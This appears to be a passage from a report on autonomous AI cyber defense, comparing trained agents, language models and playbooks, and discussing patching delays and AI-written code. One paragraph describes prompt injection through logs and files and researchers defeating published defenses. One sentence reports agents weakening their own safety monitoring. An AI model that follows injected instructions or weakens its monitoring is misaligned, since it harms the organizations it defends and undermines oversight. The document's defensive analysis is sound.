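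The best-known tests of autonomous cyber defense are the CAGE Challenges, contests in a simulated network. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the second, in which a defender protected a factory's network. At each step, the defender chose among 145 actions, such as examining a machine, setting up a decoy or restoring a machine to a clean state. It lost one point each time it restored a machine and ten whenever the attacker disrupted the main server.

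The best entries generally combined several defenders, each trained against a different attacker, with a selector that identified which attacker was present. A defender trained against only one attacker did poorly against the others. When no attacker was present, almost every entry got a perfect score, meaning it restored nothing by mistake. This is weak evidence about false alarms in a busy office because, as *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) notes, the simulator includes too little ordinary user activity.

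Few evaluations compare trained defenders directly with playbooks. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reproduces one from the contest's organizers, in which a trained defender clearly outscored a fixed rule that could only restore machines. The rule was a weak baseline, since a real playbook could also isolate machines or close an intruder's sessions.

In the fourth challenge, several agents defend a larger company network together. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the challenge's two leading defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*. KEEP restored about 77 machines per simulated episode, but the attacker controlled only 45.6% of them at the time, so about 42 of the restorations were unnecessary. KEEP still did better than chance, because the attacker controlled only about 19% of the machines KEEP could restore at any moment. A needless restoration loses one point in the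 simulation, but at Norwell it could wipe an employee's laptop during the workday.

Rice and colleagues also designed a more destructive attacker. Against it, KEEP lost about 1,116 points per episode and H-MARL Expert about 843. A hand-written rule that could see exactly which machines the attacker controlled lost about 275, calculated from their figures. The comparison is unfair to the trained defenders because no real playbook has such perfect information, but it shows that better detection, even with a simple rule, could have removed about three-quarters of KEEP's losses.

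Trained defenders are also brittle. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) used an AI attacker that learned from its results. It worsened the scores of four defenders from the fourth challenge by an average of 628%. Dotterrer and colleagues explain that these defenders are usually built for a network of fixed size and a fixed list of actions, so on a real network, a company may have to retrain its defender after adding machines. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in real use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning. However, playbooks that isolate or restore machines without approval are already in use.

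Language models may adapt better. Castro, Campbell and colleagues tested them in the fourth challenge, partly because the models can explain their actions (*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, 2025). Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah then compared language models with trained defenders in simulated networks of up to 1,010 machines (*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, 2026). Each defender had a planner that chose which part of the network to protect and an executor that could set up a decoy there, isolate a machine or do nothing.

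| Planner | Executor | Steps in which the attacker disrupted its target (1,010 machines) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 15.20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Trained | 9.25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.00% |

The first defender had been trained specifically for this network, while the language model had no training for the task. But the attacker succeeded in 11.6% of steps when another language model of the same size, specialized for security, filled both roles. The attacker followed a script, and there was no playbook for comparison. The reported measures don't count wrongful isolations, so a defender that isolated half the company could still score well. The simulation also moves in steps, and the attacker waits while the model generates its response, so *C* is effectively zero.

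The best result came from an agent with only three possible actions. This result supports the case for an adaptive agent with limits, but it isn't evidence that a defender needs open-ended discretion.

### Automatic containment in real networks

Microsoft sells a system that automatically isolates machines and accounts during an attack, and reports that it halts ransomware in three minutes on average. That would be fast enough against the average intruder in CrowdStrike's data but too slow against the fastest. The system acts only when its confidence that an attack is under way exceeds 99.99%, though this threshold is not a measured error rate.

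The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is real, *L* the loss that isolation would prevent, and *W* the cost of isolating a machine by mistake. Isolation is worthwhile if:

*p* > *W* / (*L* + *W*)

If a successful attack would cost Norwell $500,000 and needlessly disconnecting the file server overnight would cost $500, the threshold is 0.1%. Disconnecting the whole company for a day might cost $50,000, which would raise the threshold to about 9%. A threshold of 99.99% would make sense only if a mistake cost 9,999 times as much as the attack.

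The formula overstates how readily Norwell should act, because it treats each alarm separately. At a threshold of 0.1%, Norwell could have 999 needless disconnections for every attack it stopped, and its customers would probably leave long before that. Microsoft has more reason for caution than Norwell, because one faulty detection rule could shut down thousands of customers at once. According to its documentation, Microsoft therefore tests new rules without letting them act, releases them gradually, and lets customers exempt particular machines and accounts. Customers can undo every automatic action, but they can't recover the lost working time.

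Errors matter less when an AI service sorts alerts than when it shuts down machines. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an average of 4,484 alerts a day for a security center. If ten of those were real, a service that judged 99% of alerts correctly would pass on about ten real alerts and 45 false ones. This would help analysts greatly, although the service would also dismiss a real alert about once every ten days. But if every alert it passed on triggered a shutdown, about four in five shutdowns would be mistakes.

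Microsoft uses an AI system for preventive checks of the code, settings and permissions of its cloud services, and its engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings. An error rate below 10% is acceptable because engineers check each finding before changing anything. The reviews take hours instead of weeks, which is far too slow to stop an intruder but fast enough to repeat often.

### Where adaptive agents beat playbooks

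A playbook works well when one clear sign justifies one prepared response. It fails mainly when an attacker avoids that sign, for example by encrypting files slowly. An adaptive agent could notice that someone had also turned off a backup and logged in from an unusual machine. None of these signs on its own would justify a shutdown, but together they might.

Agents are also better at choosing among many responses. The second CAGE Challenge has 145 actions, which allow about three million possible sequences of three. A good rule can cover many situations without a separate playbook for each sequence, but an agent can choose a response that suits the case, such as closing one stolen session instead of disconnecting a server that 50 customers are using.

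An agent is most useful when an intruder keeps moving. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that AI-powered malware could operate inside a network with little or no contact with its controllers. Cutting Norwell's internet connection would stop the malware from sending out data but not from spreading inside the network. Someone would have to find each infected machine, and what they found on one could change where they looked next.

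Norwell can combine the playbook and the agent. The playbook disconnects the server after 31 seconds, and the agent then investigates while the server is offline. If the agent finds after five minutes that the alarm was false, it can recommend reconnecting the server and present its evidence, so the administrator only has to confirm the conclusion. Letting the agent reconnect the server itself would save more time but would give the intruder a reason to deceive it. Norwell might allow this only when the alarm had a harmless cause that the administrators had recorded beforehand, such as a planned data migration.

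The best entries in the second CAGE Challenge similarly used a selector to choose among defenders that the contestants had prepared. Norwell's agent could also choose among tested playbooks instead of inventing its own actions. This would make it somewhat less flexible, but the administrators would know everything it could do.

### When the defender causes the damage

Fast changes by privileged software can cause widespread damage even when no AI agent is involved. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update for its security software, which has deep access to Windows so that it can stop attacks. By Microsoft's estimate, about 8.5 million computers crashed, and airlines and hospitals had to cancel services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. If the company had first sent it to 1% of those computers, only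 about 85,000 would have crashed. The other 99% would have waited longer for the new protection, but that delay is usually much less harmful than a worldwide failure. A defensive agent that can change every machine at once carries the same risk, and may make changes that nobody has tested.

An attacker can also use an automatic defense against its owner. Someone who knew what triggers Norwell's playbook could rename many files every evening, and Norwell would keep disconnecting its own customers. The administrators could limit automatic disconnections to two a night, but the attacker could then use up both before starting the real attack.

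Intruders can hijack agents built on language models by hiding instructions in the logs and files the agents read, because the agents cannot reliably tell instructions from data. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a test in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind got past 12 recently published defenses against such manipulation, with success rates above 90% for most.

The October 2026 theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance involved a hijacked AI tool. The Record reports that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was one of Binance's own and that nothing else about the attack was new. The attackers might have succeeded without the tool, but the case shows that a company's AI tools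 are part of its attack surface.

An agent can also weaken security without an attacker's help. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

Human supervision helps only if the agent receives the order to stop. In the fourth CAGE Challenge, the simulator silently discards any order sent to a defender still carrying out an earlier action. When Rice and colleagues added a simulated supervisor, about 40% of its orders to the defender KEEP and 64% of its orders to the defender H-MARL Expert never ran. This is a feature of one simulator, but a company with a real agent should test whether its staff can interrupt the agent during a task.

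### Matching tasks to levels of autonomy

The table places Norwell's response tasks on the ladder of defenses according to how soon each must happen and how much harm a mistake would do.

| Task | Time available | Harm from a mistake | Suitable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block connections that are never needed | None | Small, if administrators test the rule first | Fixed control |
| Check settings and permissions | Hours or days | Small, since a person reviews the findings | AI service |
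| Sort alerts | Seconds to minutes | A missed intruder | AI service, run on every alert |
| Isolate a laptop or close a session | Seconds | One employee stops working for a while | Playbook |
| Disconnect the file server | Seconds | Customers can't upload papers | Playbook, with a limit on repeated use |
| Trace an intruder across machines | Minutes to hours | Wasted time or a few isolated laptops | Adaptive agent with limits |
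| Disconnect the whole company | Seconds to minutes | A day's lost business | Playbook with a strict condition, otherwise a person |
| Replace passwords and rebuild machines | Hours to days | Lost data or a returning intruder | A person, with AI services preparing the work |
| Update security software everywhere | Hours to days | Every machine fails at once | A person, in stages |

The appropriate level of autonomy can change with the time of day. At noon, an administrator could approve disconnecting the file server within a minute or two, so Norwell might use the playbook only at night. The level also depends on the evidence that the agent does a particular task well. Six months of sorting alerts well justifies giving an agent more autonomy in sorting alerts, but doesn't justify letting it delete accounts.

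None of these tasks needs an open-ended agent. Even against a new, very fast and ruinous attack, such an agent would first have to work out what was happening, which takes time, while a playbook that disconnects everything can run without that step. For a hospital that can't safely disconnect everything, designers would have to prepare another emergency response, such as moving patient monitors to a separate network. An agent could then choose when to use it and which wards to move first.

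## Which defenders can rely on prevention

Norwell needs automatic responses partly because it can't repair its own file server. Some defenders have much more control over their software, so they can rely more on prevention. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Defender | Who can change the code | How long an update takes | Can the system stop for an update? | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
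| Phone or browser maker | The maker | Often days, through automatic updates | Yes, for a restart | Deceived users and devices too old for updates |
| Cloud provider | The provider | Hours to days on its own machines | Usually, because other machines take over the work | Customers' passwords and settings |
| Company running others' software | The vendors | Weeks | At night or on weekends | Unpatched machines and staff accounts |
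| Hospital or utility with old equipment | The manufacturer, if it still exists | Months, or never | Rarely | The equipment and whatever connects to it |
| Volunteer open-source project | The maintainers | Often months, plus the time users take to install it | Yes, since most projects run no service | Every product that contains the old version |

Phone makers, browser makers and cloud providers are best placed to rely on prevention because they write fixes and also deliver them. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) point out that cloud services get repairs faster than software that customers run themselves, so Norwell could improve its security by replacing its file server with a cloud service. It would still have to watch for stolen passwords, since few of Mandiant's cloud cases began with an exploit.

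Even these companies can't rely on prevention for everything they run. Attackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft in 2023, and a US review board partly blamed an "inadequate" security culture. A browser maker may be able to protect its browser mostly through prevention, but its office network has employees and passwords like any other.

Volunteer projects can change their code at any time but have few people to do it. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, the volume of reports led curl and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty to stop rewarding people who find flaws.

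### How long patches wait

Verizon's yearly report on data breaches has the broadest figures on patching. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that 13,000 organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. IT Brew's *By the numbers* adds that the median organization had 16 of these flaws to patch, up from 11. The data end in October 2025, before AI models began finding flaws in large numbers, so the delays may be longer now.

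The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with patching records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a median of only nine days between detecting a flaw and closing it. The figure is probably so low because Qualys counts each affected machine separately. A full fix has to reach all of them, since an attacker may need only one unpatched machine. If each machine has a 50% chance of getting the patch in any nine-day period, a company with 20 affected machines would need about 44 days to have an even chance of patching them all.

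Organizations closed more flaws in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number of cases to fix grew by 78%, to 527 million. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of cases were still open, compared with 27% in 2024. Abbasi concludes that only automatic patching can close the gap. Qualys sells tools for this, but the figures suggest that a process built on human approval has reached its limit. Automatic patching needs little autonomy, because a playbook could install each patch in stages and stop if the first machines fail.

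### Equipment that nobody can patch

Some equipment gets patches late or never. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public in 2014, let attackers steal sensitive data from servers. As Murphy and Stone recount, operators of ordinary web servers could upgrade quickly, but owners of industrial control systems had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its software. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, they never got a patch.

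Installation can add a longer delay. If a water plant stops for maintenance once a year, a patch that arrives at a random time waits six months on average. Support may also end long before the equipment wears out. A hospital that uses a scanner for 15 years but gets updates for only ten will run it without patches for the last five years.

The problem is most urgent for edge devices, such as routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways, because attackers can reach them from the internet. In a February 2026 fact sheet published on the FBI's IC3 website, US and British agencies warn that state attackers use unsupported edge devices to enter networks and stay there. CISA has ordered federal civilian agencies to replace such devices within 12 to 18 months (Paganini, 2026, *CISA pushes Federal agencies to retire end-of-support edge devices*). An agency could therefore comply and still spend more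 than a year using a firewall that its vendor no longer patches. Supported devices are often unpatched too. SecurityWeek reports that organizations in Verizon's 2025 study fully fixed only about 54% of edge-device flaws during the year.

A hospital can reduce the danger from an old scanner by letting it connect only to the server that stores its images. It also has to watch that connection, because the scanner's flaws will remain. Monitoring can be simple, since a scanner does the same few things every day and any new connection stands out. Responding is harder, because a playbook that disconnected the scanner during an examination could hurt a patient. The hospital could instead block the scanner's unusual connections and leave the machine running.

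### Trailing-edge organizations

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that rely on old software, understaff their security teams and install patches slowly. They argue that people debating whether AI favors attack or defense assume defenders will invest as the danger grows, when many do not. In a UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained staff in security during the past year.

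Such neglect may have been a reasonable gamble. Skilled attackers were scarce, there were more vulnerable companies than they could attack, and some feared arrest. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove these limits by making attacks cheaper, possible for less skilled people, and harder to trace. They also expect attackers to turn a published patch into an exploit much faster. A company that caught up with today's best defenders would therefore still patch too slowly.

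Two attacks in 2017 show how much damage known flaws can do. WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of computers two months after Microsoft had released a patch, and caused over $4 billion in losses. The credit-reporting company Equifax patched a serious flaw within days of being warned but missed one old web application. Attackers used that application to steal records on about 148 million Americans, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. Auditors had earlier told the company to make an accurate inventory of its systems. Better prevention would have stopped the theft, and faster detection would have reduced it.

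These famous disasters predate the current AI models, so they can't show how much more often attackers will target small companies. The economic argument is stronger, because cheaper attempts make companies as small as Norwell worth attacking. Verizon's data are also consistent with slow patching, although CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame patching delays more than AI for the rise in exploits.

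One of Murphy and Stone's assumptions is out of date. They wrote that the speed of producing fixes was not a bottleneck, because vendors met the deadline for fixing nearly all the flaws that Google's researchers reported. Project Glasswing has since overwhelmed many volunteer maintainers, so some users now have to wait for maintainers to write a patch.

Their proposals for companies are modest:

- Give one executive the authority to order security changes.
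- Consider a vendor's security record before buying.
- Measure how long a patch takes to reach every affected machine.
- Use AI tools to review the company's own code.
- Keep a complete inventory of systems.

One proposal is for governments to let people sue companies that lose their data through negligence, with a legal minimum for reasonable security. Since small companies may ignore the threat of lawsuits, governments would also subsidize security audits and services for them. The subsidy would probably help Norwell more than the threat of lawsuits would, because its two administrators already have too little time.

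### The CSIS strategy

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 strategy from the Washington think tank CSIS, would shift more of the work to organizations with the money and skills. Defenders would first use the best AI models to find and patch flaws, ideally within a few months, and then install AI systems that constantly monitor for new flaws and attacks. Congress would pay for work on open-source software, small businesses and local utilities, and technology companies would release some of their tools for free.

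The strategy also proposes a national record of breaches so that defenders can recognize similar attacks. According to the strategy, small businesses may be at less risk as more of them move their data to the cloud, though some may choose not to, and the connection to the cloud can remain a weak point. A June 2026 executive order created a clearinghouse, led by the US Treasury, that would help decide which flaws to fix first.

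The most promising proposal may be a security standard for all software the federal government buys. Vendors often sell the same product to everyone, so Norwell could benefit without hiring anyone. Old control systems in power and water plants would benefit less, because CSIS expects them to need expensive custom repairs. CSIS also acknowledges that the best results for AI defenses still come from pilots and controlled tests.

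CSIS includes both searching for flaws and searching for intruders in constant monitoring. Scheduled AI services can search for flaws. For intrusions, CSIS suggests that AI handle minor incidents first, under human oversight, which suits playbooks and limited agents better than open-ended agents.

### New code written by AI

Prevention should become easier as developers replace old code, but AI tools are also producing new code very quickly. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites Google as saying that agents generate 75% of its new code. If AI triples the amount of new code, that code must have a third as many flaws per line to keep the number of new flaws constant.

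Estimates of how secure AI-written code is vary, largely because studies test different things. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports that models wrote secure code in 56% of test tasks, almost the same as in 2025, and that the best model reached 68%. Veracode, which sells security tools, tested the models without agents' tools and didn't ask them for secure code. The tasks targeted known kinds of flaws, so the result doesn't mean that 44% of all AI-written code is insecure.

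In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) examined changes that agents and people had submitted to popular open-source projects. Only 2.9% of the agents' changes contained a suspicious pattern, such as a password written into the code, compared with 4.6% of people's. People may have given agents easier tasks, and a search for patterns misses many flaws. The changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they are weak evidence about newer agents.

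Sun and colleagues tested whether agents copy flaws from the code around them. They took real C and C++ projects, removed a piece of code where a memory flaw had once occurred, and asked agents to write it again. They used two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere was safe and one where it was flawed. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that passed the test in 91% of attempts when the similar code was safe and 42% when it was flawed. The average gap across five models was 35 percentage points.

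The experiment used only 20 pairs of tasks, which the researchers chose because the projects contained similar code, so the effect in ordinary work is probably smaller. When agents wrote separate web applications next to flawed ones, their success rate was only 3.4 points lower than when they worked alone. Still, defenders have another reason to repair old code, because agents may otherwise reproduce its flaws. Reviewing new code would also help. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. If 58 of 100 pieces of code were flawed, such a review could reduce that to about 17, if someone fixed every flaw it found.

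In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026), two agents built 400 web applications, half of them with a paragraph of security requirements. Adding the paragraph reduced scanner-reported problems by a third, though nobody confirmed that attackers could exploit them. It also roughly doubled the number of outside software packages the applications relied on. Each package needs its own updates, so some of the risk moved from the new code to code that other people maintain.

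Researchers at Georgia Tech count published flaws that they can trace to AI-written code. Their count rose from six in January 2026 to 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. One of the researchers estimates in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the true number is five to ten times higher, because many projects remove the traces of AI. The rise may simply reflect how much more code AI now writes.

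AI-written code will probably help careful software makers and hurt companies that install it without reviewing it. Mozilla can have several AI services check a change before release. If a Norwell administrator asked an agent for a customer upload page and put it online the same day, perhaps nobody would ever check it. Schneier notes that attackers usually can't get a copy of such custom software to study, which gives Norwell some protection, but no vendor would be looking for its flaws.

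### When fixed defenses are enough

Fixed defenses can be enough for a system that has a small, stable function, a clear specification, updates that its owner controls and few human users. The system should meet all four conditions. Firefox, for example, has well-controlled updates, but it is large and changes often, so attackers can still find new flaws in it. DARPA's modified helicopter comes closer to meeting all four, although its proofs did not cover attacks on the hardware or stolen keys. Each system in the table illustrates one condition.

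| Condition | Fixed defenses can be enough | Continuous response is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Small and stable: the seL4 kernel | Large and changing: Hugging Face's production clusters |
| Specification | Clear and short: lean-zip, which must return the original file | Different for every organization: SharePoint, where each company decides who may open which files |
| Updates | Under the maker's control: Firefox | Late or unavailable: industrial control systems that never got a fix for Heartbleed |
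| Human users | Few: the mission computer in DARPA's helicopter | Many people whom attackers can deceive: Binance, where the attackers used sham job interviews |
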